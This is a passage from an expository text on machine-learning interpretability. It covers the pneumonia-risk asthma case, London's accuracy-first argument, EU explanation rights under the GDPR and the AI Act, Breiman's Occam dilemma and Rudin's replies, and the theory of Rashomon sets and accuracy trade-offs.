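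Testing the model on held-back patients could not have revealed this fault. Those patients came from the same records, so the ones with asthma had usually gone to intensive care too, and low risk predictions for them were accurate. Correcting the model would probably have made it slightly less accurate on the test data. The label recorded whether patients died with the care they received, but the hospitals needed to know whether they would die without it. The wolf classifier that relied on snow had a similar fault, since it would have done well on any test photographs in which wolves stood in snow and huskies did not.

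The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they were more worried about faults they had not found. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, in which case a network might have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned that asthma lowered risk too, but the researchers could see the weight responsible and change it.

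Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, though not the one behind the figures of 0.86 and 0.77. The dataset they used has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11%) died. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model, GA2M, is a generalized additive model with added terms for pairs of features. It has one term for each of the 46 features and one for each of 10 pairs, out of 1,035 possible pairs.

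| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The comparison doesn't include a new neural network. Caruana and colleagues say that the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would give them an AUC of around 0.86, about the same as GA2M's. The much larger gap of 0.09 comes from other data and predates the invention of random forests. The logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it could not fit curves, so medical experts had divided features such as age into ranges for it. When GA2M had to use the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

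GA2M learned the asthma pattern like the earlier models, but the term for asthma was there for anyone to see and edit. The terms add up to a patient's risk score, which a standard formula turns into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of about −2.2 means a 10% risk of dying, which is roughly the average in these data. If asthma subtracted 0.5 (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient with asthma would score −2.7 and have a predicted risk of about 6%. The asthma term is wrong for this purpose, so Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing it, which would bring her risk back to 10%, or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the score. If the experts made it +0.5, her risk would be about 15%. They would have to estimate the figure, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care and so provide little evidence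 of how large it should be.

The new model also revealed patterns that the 1990s project had missed. A history of chest pain or chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the old neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern and another for heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them. These patterns support the project's caution better than the asthma rule, which the researchers knew about and could have corrected for.

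Knowing the reasons can also distinguish cases with nearly identical predictions. Caruana and colleagues trained another GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It gave two patients almost the same risk, about 93%. For one, the largest contributions came from earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past 12 months. For the other, they came from drug doses that suggested aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that was not responding well. Presumably these patients needed different kinds of help. The model could not determine what kind, because it had learned only that high doses of those drugs tend to accompany readmission. Caruana and colleagues leave it to doctors to infer the underlying causes.

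### Should accuracy come first?

The philosopher Alex John London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. He thinks people expect medical experts to explain their decisions the way a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand. Engineers can do this because they know the relevant causes fairly completely, but doctors usually do not. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

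Medical explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed it was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

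London concludes that where people know little about causes, they should care more about whether a method works than about why it works. A less accurate diagnostic model will miss some diseases and send some healthy people for unnecessary tests. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless they offer patients some benefit that makes up for these errors.

London points out that the asthma prediction was correct for patients who received standard care. A hospital could even have used it to look for other groups who might benefit from more care than usual. The mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to admit. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.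 He calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

London's rule would have kept the neural networks away from admissions, because nobody had tested them on that task. Such a test would have been difficult, because it would have meant sending home some patients whom doctors would normally admit, and Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care in this way is usually unethical. Someone would also have had to realise that predicting deaths under standard care and choosing whom to admit were different tasks. A careful statistician could have worked this out by asking how hospitals had treated the patients in the records, but the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule about asthma. London seems right that reading a model is no substitute for testing it on the intended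 task, though reading it can show people that they have tested it on a different task.

He also warns that readable models make it tempting to mistake associations for causes. Caruana and colleagues agree that this is tempting. If a doctor had read in the model that asthma lowers the risk of dying and believed it, the readable model would have been as dangerous as the network, and perhaps more persuasive.

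Some of London's critics argue that a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if her doctor interprets it properly and she accepts it, so a less accurate model that people can understand may sometimes lead to better health. In that case, they say, preferring the most accurate black box could itself be what London called a lethal prejudice. They may be right, but that depends on how doctors and patients behave, and experiments have not consistently found that people use readable models better. London already wants hospitals to compare new systems with current care in trials that measure patients' health, and those trials would detect any such benefit. Both sides also tend to discuss cases in which the readable model is less accurate, but on the pneumonia data the two additive models had the highest AUCs in the comparison.

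London's argument is weaker outside medicine, because people who are refused something may want to dispute the refusal. Even excellent evidence that the lender's model usually refuses the right people would not help Ana discover that it had counted somebody else's missed payment as hers.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. In most cases, they may also contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information must contain.

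A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told CK that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she had not received a sufficient explanation, but Vienna's authorities rejected her request to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which consulted an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

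In February 2025, the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people could not easily understand them. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse the company from this duty. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

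This is quite close to Miller's definition of interpretability. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story unrelated to the decision, and the explanation has to suit the person who receives it. The Court does not require a model that people can read directly. A lender could keep its forest and tell Ana that one fewer missed payment would have got her the loan, but the lender would choose which changes to mention.

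The judgment says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to understand how. The press release is not binding, but the addition seems fair, because a list of features alone would not explain any procedure. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this.

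The CJEU also takes a broad view of what counts as an automated decision. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 judgment about another credit agency, SCHUFA. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

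Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the one that built it. The right also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output, so a lender could not avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, except safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

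It is less clear when this right takes effect. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the AI Act, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems that way do not apply yet, so a lender could argue that Ana has to wait until December 2027. Until then, she would have a stronger case under the GDPR, provided that the program refused her without a loan officer having any real say.

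## The claim that accuracy and interpretability pull against each other

European law does not require the lender to replace its forest with a simpler model, as long as the lender can explain each refusal. The lender will want to keep the forest if it makes fewer mistakes, and many people assume that it does. The best-known argument for this assumption comes from Breiman (2001), who wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and who treated simplicity and interpretability as the same thing.

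### Breiman's dilemma

Leo Breiman spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant, working on problems such as forecasting ozone levels in Los Angeles, before he joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. He helped invent CART (Classification and Regression Trees), a standard method for growing decision trees, and later developed random forests. His essay is mainly a complaint about other statisticians. He thought most of them assumed that a simple formula plus random noise had produced their data, then drew conclusions from the formula without checking how well it predicted anything. He preferred to treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for the algorithm that best predicted new cases.

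Breiman called this drawback the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because working out how 100 trees had arrived at a vote would be extremely difficult.

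Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability partly because of his own experience. In the late 1970s he studied why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, and explained a large tree to the state's assembled judges. One split separated District N, where delays were longer, from the other districts. As he left, he heard one judge tell another that he had known those guys in District N were dragging their feet. The judge had understood the tree, but he may have read too much into it, since District N might have had harder cases.

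To grade the models on prediction, he compared CART trees with forests on ten data sets. For each of the five smaller sets, he held back a random tenth of the cases, trained both models on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The larger ones came with separate test sets.

| Data set | Error rate of a single tree (%) | Error rate of a forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
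| Ionosphere | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate than the tree on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On the letters it made about a quarter as many mistakes, while on the diabetes data it was only about one percentage point better. On the shuttle data the forest made roughly one mistake in 14,500 test cases and the tree made roughly nine, a large ratio but a small difference. A neural network built specially for the digits did better than the forest, with an error rate of 5.1%.

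This is good evidence that forests predict better than CART trees. It is weaker evidence for a general conflict between accuracy and interpretability, because CART trees are the only readable models in the table. Breiman also graded interpretability by his own opinion, although he measured prediction.

### Accurate information

Breiman advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. He thought that asking people to choose between accuracy and interpretability was a mistake. In his view, people want a model to give them reliable information about how the inputs relate to the outcome, and a simple model that predicts badly is a poor source of it.

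His main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 variables lowered this only to 17.4%, while a forest reached 12.3%. The most important variables also differed between the two models. In the regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty. For the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among patients held back from training, so that the variable no longer carried any information, and recorded how much the error rate rose. The rise was largest for variables 12 and 17. A forest that used only one of these two had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they were highly correlated.

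This is a strong argument if one wants to learn about hepatitis, because somebody who trusted the regression for being easy to read would have studied the wrong variables. But it does not settle the matter for Ana, who wants to understand the lender's model rather than borrowers in general. One can see exactly how a logistic regression reaches its decisions even when it predicts badly. Breiman's shuffling measures how much a variable matters over many patients, so it would not explain why the forest predicted that a particular patient would die.

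### Replies from Efron, Cox and a credit-scoring company

The journal printed the essay with comments from other statisticians. Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily cheat by accident. They may pick favourable examples, or put less effort into tuning "the dull old standard" than into tuning the new method. He also thought that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, but Peter Gregory of Stanford's medical school, who had studied the hepatitis patients to make predictions, also wanted to understand the disease. Breiman replied that he too had been grimly sceptical of neural networks until a 1992 conference, where he saw them solve one difficult prediction problem after another.

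David Cox accepted that a black box might be better for some tasks, such as short-term flood forecasting, but people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. One of his examples was predicting how many cancers the United States would avoid by cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. The pneumonia models illustrate his point, because they accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but hospitals needed to know what would happen without that care.

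The most awkward reply for Breiman came from Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac. His scorecard used 27 facts about each customer and 162 weights, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network that had 2,000 weights and was developed on the same data. Although few people could keep 162 weights in mind, each customer's score is a sum of 27 numbers. Hoadley's clients insisted on models they could interpret, and sometimes lawyers and regulators had to approve them too. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He wrote that in credit rating, accuracy has priority and interpretability is "a secondary goal that can be finessed".

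One result is not enough to show whether Breiman or Hoadley was right about credit scoring in general. Hoadley's scorecard also gives Breiman some support, because it beat the company's more traditional scorecards, which used fewer facts, typically about 15. It beat them on the original test data and on data from one, two and three years later.

### The DARPA chart

DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and funded research under it from 2017 to 2021. The programme's managers illustrated the claimed trade-off with a graph that ranked families of models by performance and explainability. Deep learning had the highest performance and the lowest explainability, and decision trees had the reverse. According to the programme's page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was a portfolio of methods that would give developers a range of options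 across this "trade space".

The managers described the graph as notional, meaning that they drew it to illustrate an idea and did not plot measurements, so it is not evidence for the trade-off. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote that the programme had "assumed" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. They added that this was consistent with research results at the time, and that the highest-performing methods were often the least explainable. The graph cannot show any exceptions to this pattern because it has only one position for each family of methods.

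### Rudin's criticism and the belief today

In her paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin rejects the belief behind the chart, calling it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She writes that when data are structured, well prepared and have meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models, such as forests and deep networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or short lists of rules. The lender's table of incomes and missed payments is data of this kind. If she is right, a lender who chose a forest because of its place on the chart might give up a readable model without gaining any accuracy.

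In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) says she thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he considered only two sorts of simple model, linear models and CART trees. Linear models are often too rigid. For example, the risk that someone will commit another crime should fall with age and then level off, but a linear model can only make it keep falling. A generalized additive model can draw the right curve and is still easy to read. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb and does not search for the best tree as a whole, which would have been impractical on the computers of 1984. Newer algorithms can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes. Breiman's B was therefore a grade for CART, and he was wrong to give it to decision trees in general. This seems right, but Rudin's essay does not provide new error rates for his ten data sets, so it remains unclear what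 grade a better tree would have earned on them.

She also separates noisy problems, where two people with identical features can have different outcomes, from problems where the input settles the answer. For example, two borrowers with Ana's income and payment record may not both repay, whereas a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate work on images and language, but says most methods do about equally well on noisy tables of data, so developers may as well choose a readable one. Breiman's table loosely fits this distinction. The forest helped a great deal with letters and digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, and hardly at all with diabetes. The breast cancer data are harder to interpret, because the forest halved the error rate there.

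Rudin learned this while predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using data going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem. She considers Hoadley's scorecard typical.

The belief still has defenders. Mumuni and Mumuni include a chart much like DARPA's in their 2025 survey and say that explainability and accuracy generally trend in opposite directions. They add that the chart assumes complex problems, and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. A lender with a few dozen meaningful features may well have one of these simpler problems. Others treat the question as open. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes both sides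 and proposes building human knowledge into neural networks during training, in the hope that such hybrids could replace black boxes.

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the existence of the trade-off "contentious". It reports that critics consider the trade-off sound in theory but seldom observed in practice, largely because there is no objective way to measure interpretability. This is an odd reason to doubt the trade-off, since without such a measure it would be hard to observe even if it existed.

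### Four claims with one name

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "trade-off" for at least four different claims:

- Across families of models, the more accurate ones are harder to follow.
- On a given task, the best interpretable model makes more mistakes than the best model of any kind.
- Such a loss is unavoidable in principle.
- Making a particular model easier to follow lowers its accuracy.

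The DARPA chart compares families of models. To test it, researchers would have to measure each family's accuracy on many tasks and how well people understand its models, for example by asking people to predict what a model would do after a change to the input. The result would depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A collection full of images would favour neural networks, while a collection of medical records might show hardly any difference between families. Models within a family also vary, since a tree with 5,000 nodes may be harder to follow than a very small network. The lender could learn little about its own applicants even from a reliable average over many tasks.

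The claim about a given task is more useful to the lender. The lender could test it by training both kinds of model on its past loans, with equal effort, and comparing their mistakes on held-back cases. It would also have to decide who needs to understand the model, because loan officers might understand a scorecard that Ana could not. If a readable model does as well as the best black box, as Hoadley's did against the neural network, the claim is false for that task. If every readable model it tries does worse, that does not prove the claim, because a better one may exist that nobody has found, which is Rudin's complaint about CART.

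An argument that Zhou and Danks set out, and then criticise, supports the claim that a loss is unavoidable. Let *M* be all the models a developer might use and *I* the intelligible ones among them. Every model in *I* is also in *M*, so

lowest error in M ≤ lowest error in I.

This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. But it only means that the best intelligible model cannot beat the best model overall, and the two may be equally good. Even a small set can include the best model or one that ties with it, so the argument is wrong to conclude that there will almost always be a loss because *I* is usually much smaller than *M*. If repayment depended on income and missed payments exactly as the lender's rule assumes, no forest could do better than the rule. The useful evidence is therefore about how often the best intelligible model matches the best model overall, and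 how large the gap is when it does not. Rudin argues that when many different models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

Zhou and Danks object instead that *I* is not a fixed set, because what counts as intelligible depends on a person's goals. Even with a deep network, people can find out which inputs made a difference by trying different ones, so for Ana's purposes *I* might include nearly everything in *M*. *I* would be much smaller for an engineer who has to repair the model.

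Before-and-after experiments can test whether making a model easier to follow lowers its accuracy. Breiman ran two on his hepatitis data, with opposite results. When he cut the logistic regression from 19 variables to the two it had weighted most heavily, its error rate rose from 17.4% to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. When he cut it to variable 12 alone, the error rate fell to 15.7%, closing about a third of the gap between the original regression and the full forest. With 155 patients, though, a difference of 1.7 percentage points amounts to fewer than three people, and Breiman knew to try variable 12 only because he had used the forest to identify it as important.

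Rossberg and colleagues simplified the features instead of the model. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about telling smokers from non-smokers by physical measurements such as blood tests. From the ten most predictive features in each dataset, they kept the five that people understood best, then compared models using those five with models using the five most predictive. They report making the features more understandable while keeping accuracy high. They have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help anyone.

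### Post-hoc explanation as a way round

Researchers often offer post-hoc explanation as a way to avoid the loss under any of the four claims, because it leaves the model and its predictions unchanged. If good explanations made forests easy to follow, forests would move towards the explainable end of the DARPA chart without becoming less accurate. The lender could use whichever model did best on its own data. In the argument about *M* and *I*, every model would become intelligible, so the two sets would be the same and there could be no gap between them. Nobody would have to shorten a tree or drop a feature to make a model easier to follow.

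All of this depends on the explanations being faithful. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a choice between two risks. Building explainability into a model during training makes its explanations more faithful, but the extra constraints may lower its accuracy. Adding explanations afterwards does not affect accuracy, but they may not follow the model's real reasons. Garouani and colleagues add that changes to an image too small for people to notice can produce misleading explanations. Rudin thinks explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, and would say that the lender had only exchanged mistakes about borrowers for mistakes about its own model. The exchange may still be worthwhile if the lender gives only explanations it can check by rerunning the forest.

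In his reply to Hoadley, Breiman told a story that shows how little people may check an explanation against the model it explains. A computer scientist he knew used neural networks to pick stocks for a large money management company. When Breiman asked how he explained the networks to clients, the scientist said that his group fitted decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs and showed the clients the trees. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Breiman's account does not include how often the trees agreed with the networks.

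## When requiring an interpretable model must cost accuracy

The subset argument that Zhou and Danks discuss shows that the best interpretable model can tie with the best model of any kind but cannot beat it. If *F* is all the models a lender might use, *G* the interpretable ones among them, and *L* the error rate a model would have on an unlimited supply of new applicants, then

lowest L in F ≤ lowest L in G.

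But even if *F* contains a better model than any in *G*, the lender may not end up with it. Training selects the model that best fits the lender's limited number of past loans, and that fit may be partly due to chance.

A trained model's error rate therefore has two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error rate of any model in the set. The estimation error is how much worse the trained model does than that. In this invented example, all the figures are percentages or percentage points:

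| | Approximation error | Estimation error, few loans | Total, few loans | Estimation error, many loans | Total, many loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *G* (interpretable models) | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| *F* (all models) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

With few loans to learn from, the lender makes fewer mistakes by restricting itself to *G*. The restriction adds 2 points of approximation error but removes 3 points of estimation error, because models in *G* are less able to fit chance details in the data. With many loans, it removes only 0.4 points of estimation error, so the interpretable model's error is 1.6 points higher.

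The inequality also requires *G* to be a subset of *F*. It does not apply if the lender compares scorecards with forests, since a scorecard is not a forest and a forest can only approximate a straight line with small steps. On the pneumonia data, both additive models had a higher AUC than the forest.

### How much data it takes

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out when each outcome is possible. They treat the demand for interpretability as a restriction on training, without defining interpretability itself. Training must pick the model with the lowest training error in *G* instead of in *F*. Most of their conclusions hold for any *G*.

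The first step is to put an upper limit on the estimation error. Every model has a gap between its error rate on the training data and its true error rate. The trained model does at least as well on the training data as the model in its set with the lowest true error rate, so its own true error rate can be higher only because of these gaps. If no gap in the set exceeds 2 points, the trained model's true error rate is at most 4 points above the lowest in the set. The largest gap in *G* cannot exceed the largest gap in *F*, because every model in *G* is also in *F*.

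The size of the gaps depends on the amount of data and on how flexible the set is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in a set can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve anyone who earns at least this much" have a VC dimension of 1. Some such rule approves any given applicant and another refuses her, but no such rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. With *m* training cases, the largest gap is very probably no more than a constant times

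√(VC dimension / m),

leaving out a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Four times as many loans would halve this limit.

If the lender has far more loans than the VC dimension of *F*, estimation error hardly matters for either set. As the data grow, each trained model's error rate approaches the lowest in its set. So if the best model in *G* is worse than the best in *F*, requiring an interpretable model must reduce accuracy once there is enough data. With less data, either trained model could be more accurate. The formula gives a smaller upper bound on estimation error for *G*, but does not guarantee that the error itself will be smaller.

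The limit for *G* can even be higher than the limit for *F*. This can happen when *F* contains an almost perfect model and *G* does not. The limit for *F* can then shrink in proportion to *C*/*m*, where *C* measures the set's flexibility and *m* is the number of cases, while the limit for *G* shrinks in proportion to √(*C*/*m*). Suppose *F* has a flexibility of 100, *G* has a flexibility of 10, and there are 10,000 cases. Ignoring constants, the limit is 100/10,000, or 1 point, for *F* and √(10/10,000), or about 3 points, for *G*. Recognising chairs in photographs may be a problem of this sort, but lending is too noisy for any model to be nearly perfect.

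### Rashomon sets

*G* may also contain a model that is nearly as good as the best in *F*. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. A larger set of accurate models is more likely to include an interpretable one. Breiman called the existence of many accurate but different models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

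Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into something one can measure. Let L̂ be the error on the training data, f̂ the model in *F* with the lowest such error, and *θ* a margin that the user chooses. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = {f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ},

and the Rashomon ratio is

size of R(F, θ) / size of F.

The size of a finite set of models is the number of models in it, and the size of an infinite set is its volume. If the lender is choosing among 100,000 models, the best of which has a training error of 10%, and the margin is 1 percentage point, then the Rashomon set contains every model with a training error of 11% or less. If it contains 1,000 models, the ratio is 1%.

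Their first theorem assumes that at least one model in *G* has a true error rate within a margin *γ* of the best in *F*, although nobody need know which one. With *n* training cases, the lowest training error in *G* is then, with probability at least 1 − *ε*, no more than

lowest L in F + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n).

With 10,000 loans and 99% confidence, the last term is about 1.5 points. If the best model in *F* has a true error rate of 10% and *γ* is 1 point, the lender will find a model in *G* with a training error of 12.5% or less. The theorem also sets a lower limit on training error in *G*, about 7.5% if *G* contains 1,000 models, so that error cannot be much lower than the best true error rate in *F*. However, the theorem assumes that *G* contains a good model, which is what the lender wants to find out. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because it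 concerns true error rates.

To get closer to an answer, they imagine drawing *G* at random from *F*. If *F* has 100,000 models and a true Rashomon ratio of 1%, a random *G* of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With a ratio of 5%, 104 models are enough, and with 0.1% it takes 5,156. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody picks interpretable models at random. Short rules are similar to one another, so they could all do badly on the same problem.

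Another theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions. First, for every model in the Rashomon set, *G* must contain a model whose predictions differ from it by no more than a distance *δ*. Second, the measure of error must be smooth, meaning that a small change in a model's predictions can change its error only slightly. If several balls of radius *δ* fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a different model from *G*, because *G* has a model within *δ* of each ball's centre. Four balls therefore guarantee at least four simple models that are about as accurate as the best complex one.

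Both conditions are demanding. A plain count of mistakes is not smooth, because raising an applicant's score from 3.99 to 4 can turn a refusal into an approval, but squared error on a bounded range is smooth. The proof relies heavily on the first condition. If the lender already knew that every good forest had a scorecard making nearly the same predictions, it would hardly need the theorem. Mathematicians have shown that some simple families can closely imitate some complex ones. For example, functions made of flat steps can imitate smooth curves, but they may need more steps than a person can read.

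### Why noise might help

These theorems are more useful if Rashomon sets are often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise in the labels is one reason they would be. Some noise is real unpredictability, such as whether a borrower will find a new job, and some is clerical error. They cite reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy. Their argument has four steps:

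1. Noise makes a model's results more variable. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. Its measured error rate rises to 26%, and the variance (the error rate times one minus the error rate) rises from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. More variable results make training error a worse guide to true error. In this example, the main term in their limit on the gap grows by about 46%.
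3. Developers notice the gap when they test on held-back data, so they switch to a simpler class of models. On four datasets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. Good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. Letting trees grow one level deeper adds far more bad trees than good ones. The researchers prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions, such as the presence of enough nearly useless features, and observed the same pattern in trees and linear models on 19 datasets.

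The fourth step compares the models in each class only with the best model in that class. If every model in a class is equally bad, the class has a Rashomon ratio of 100%, so a high ratio does not show that simple models match complex ones. That claim depends on the third step, in which the developer switches to the simpler class because it does at least as well on held-back data.

Semenova and colleagues also tested noise without changing the class of models. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the good decision trees of depth 4. On average, the number went up. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. Flipping each label with probability *ρ* turns an error rate of *e* into

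ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e,

so it shrinks every difference between two models by a factor of 1 − 2*ρ*. If two models have error rates of 10% and 11.5%, flipping 20% of the labels gives them 26% and 26.9%. With a margin of 1 point, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before and is now inside it.

Whether this is good news for the lender depends on the source of the noise. If borrowers' lives are unpredictable, the two models really will make almost the same number of mistakes about who repays. If clerks recorded some repaid loans as defaults, the better model is still 1.5 points better at predicting what borrowers actually do, but the gap looks smaller when measured against the faulty records.

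Breiman described the Rashomon effect and his dilemma about accuracy and simplicity in the same essay. Rudin argues that the two do not occur together if there is enough noise and the simpler class of models can represent the complex one well enough. She adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that even if a complex process produced the data, developers may have to use a simpler class to avoid fitting the noise.

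This is persuasive for small datasets, but Semenova and colleagues go too far when they say that developers who suspect some noise can expect simple models to do well. Noise shrinks the difference between two models without removing it, and a lender with millions of loans can train a complex model with very little estimation error. The remaining 0.9 points could be worth a lot of money. Semenova and colleagues do admit that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, not proofs.

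### Finding a simple model and understanding it

These results don't show that the Rashomon set is large for the lender's own loans. Researchers can list every good tree if the trees are small, but not every good neural network. Semenova and colleagues suggest getting an easier clue by training several standard kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. If a forest, a neural network and a logistic regression all have error rates of about 10% on loans held back from training, the Rashomon set may well be large, and it is probably worth looking for a short scorecard that is equally accurate. If the forest is much more accurate than the others, the search is less promising.

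They found a similar pattern on all 52 datasets as they allowed more complex trees or polynomials. At first, the lowest training error fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio fell. They recommend choosing a model near this turning point, because extra complexity beyond it mainly adds bad models.

Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be hard. Searching for the best sparse scorecard or the best small tree can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the interpretable model is just as accurate as the alternative but much harder to find. Suppose a borrower defaults whenever at least one of three descriptions fits, and each description is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "rents, earns under 20,000 and has missed a payment". This rule is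 short and easy to read. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast general method can learn such a rule from examples and express it in this form, even when the rule fits the data perfectly.

The problem becomes easy if the lender accepts a longer version of the rule, written as a list of clauses that must all hold, each requiring at least one of three conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 40 possible conditions, counting each feature and its opposite, so there are 40³ = 64,000 clauses. A program can start with all of them and cross out every clause that some past defaulter fails. The remaining clauses fit all the past loans, but there may be thousands of them. The short, interpretable rule takes more computing time to find but needs less data. The limit on the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features for the short rule,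 and with the cube of that number for the longer version.

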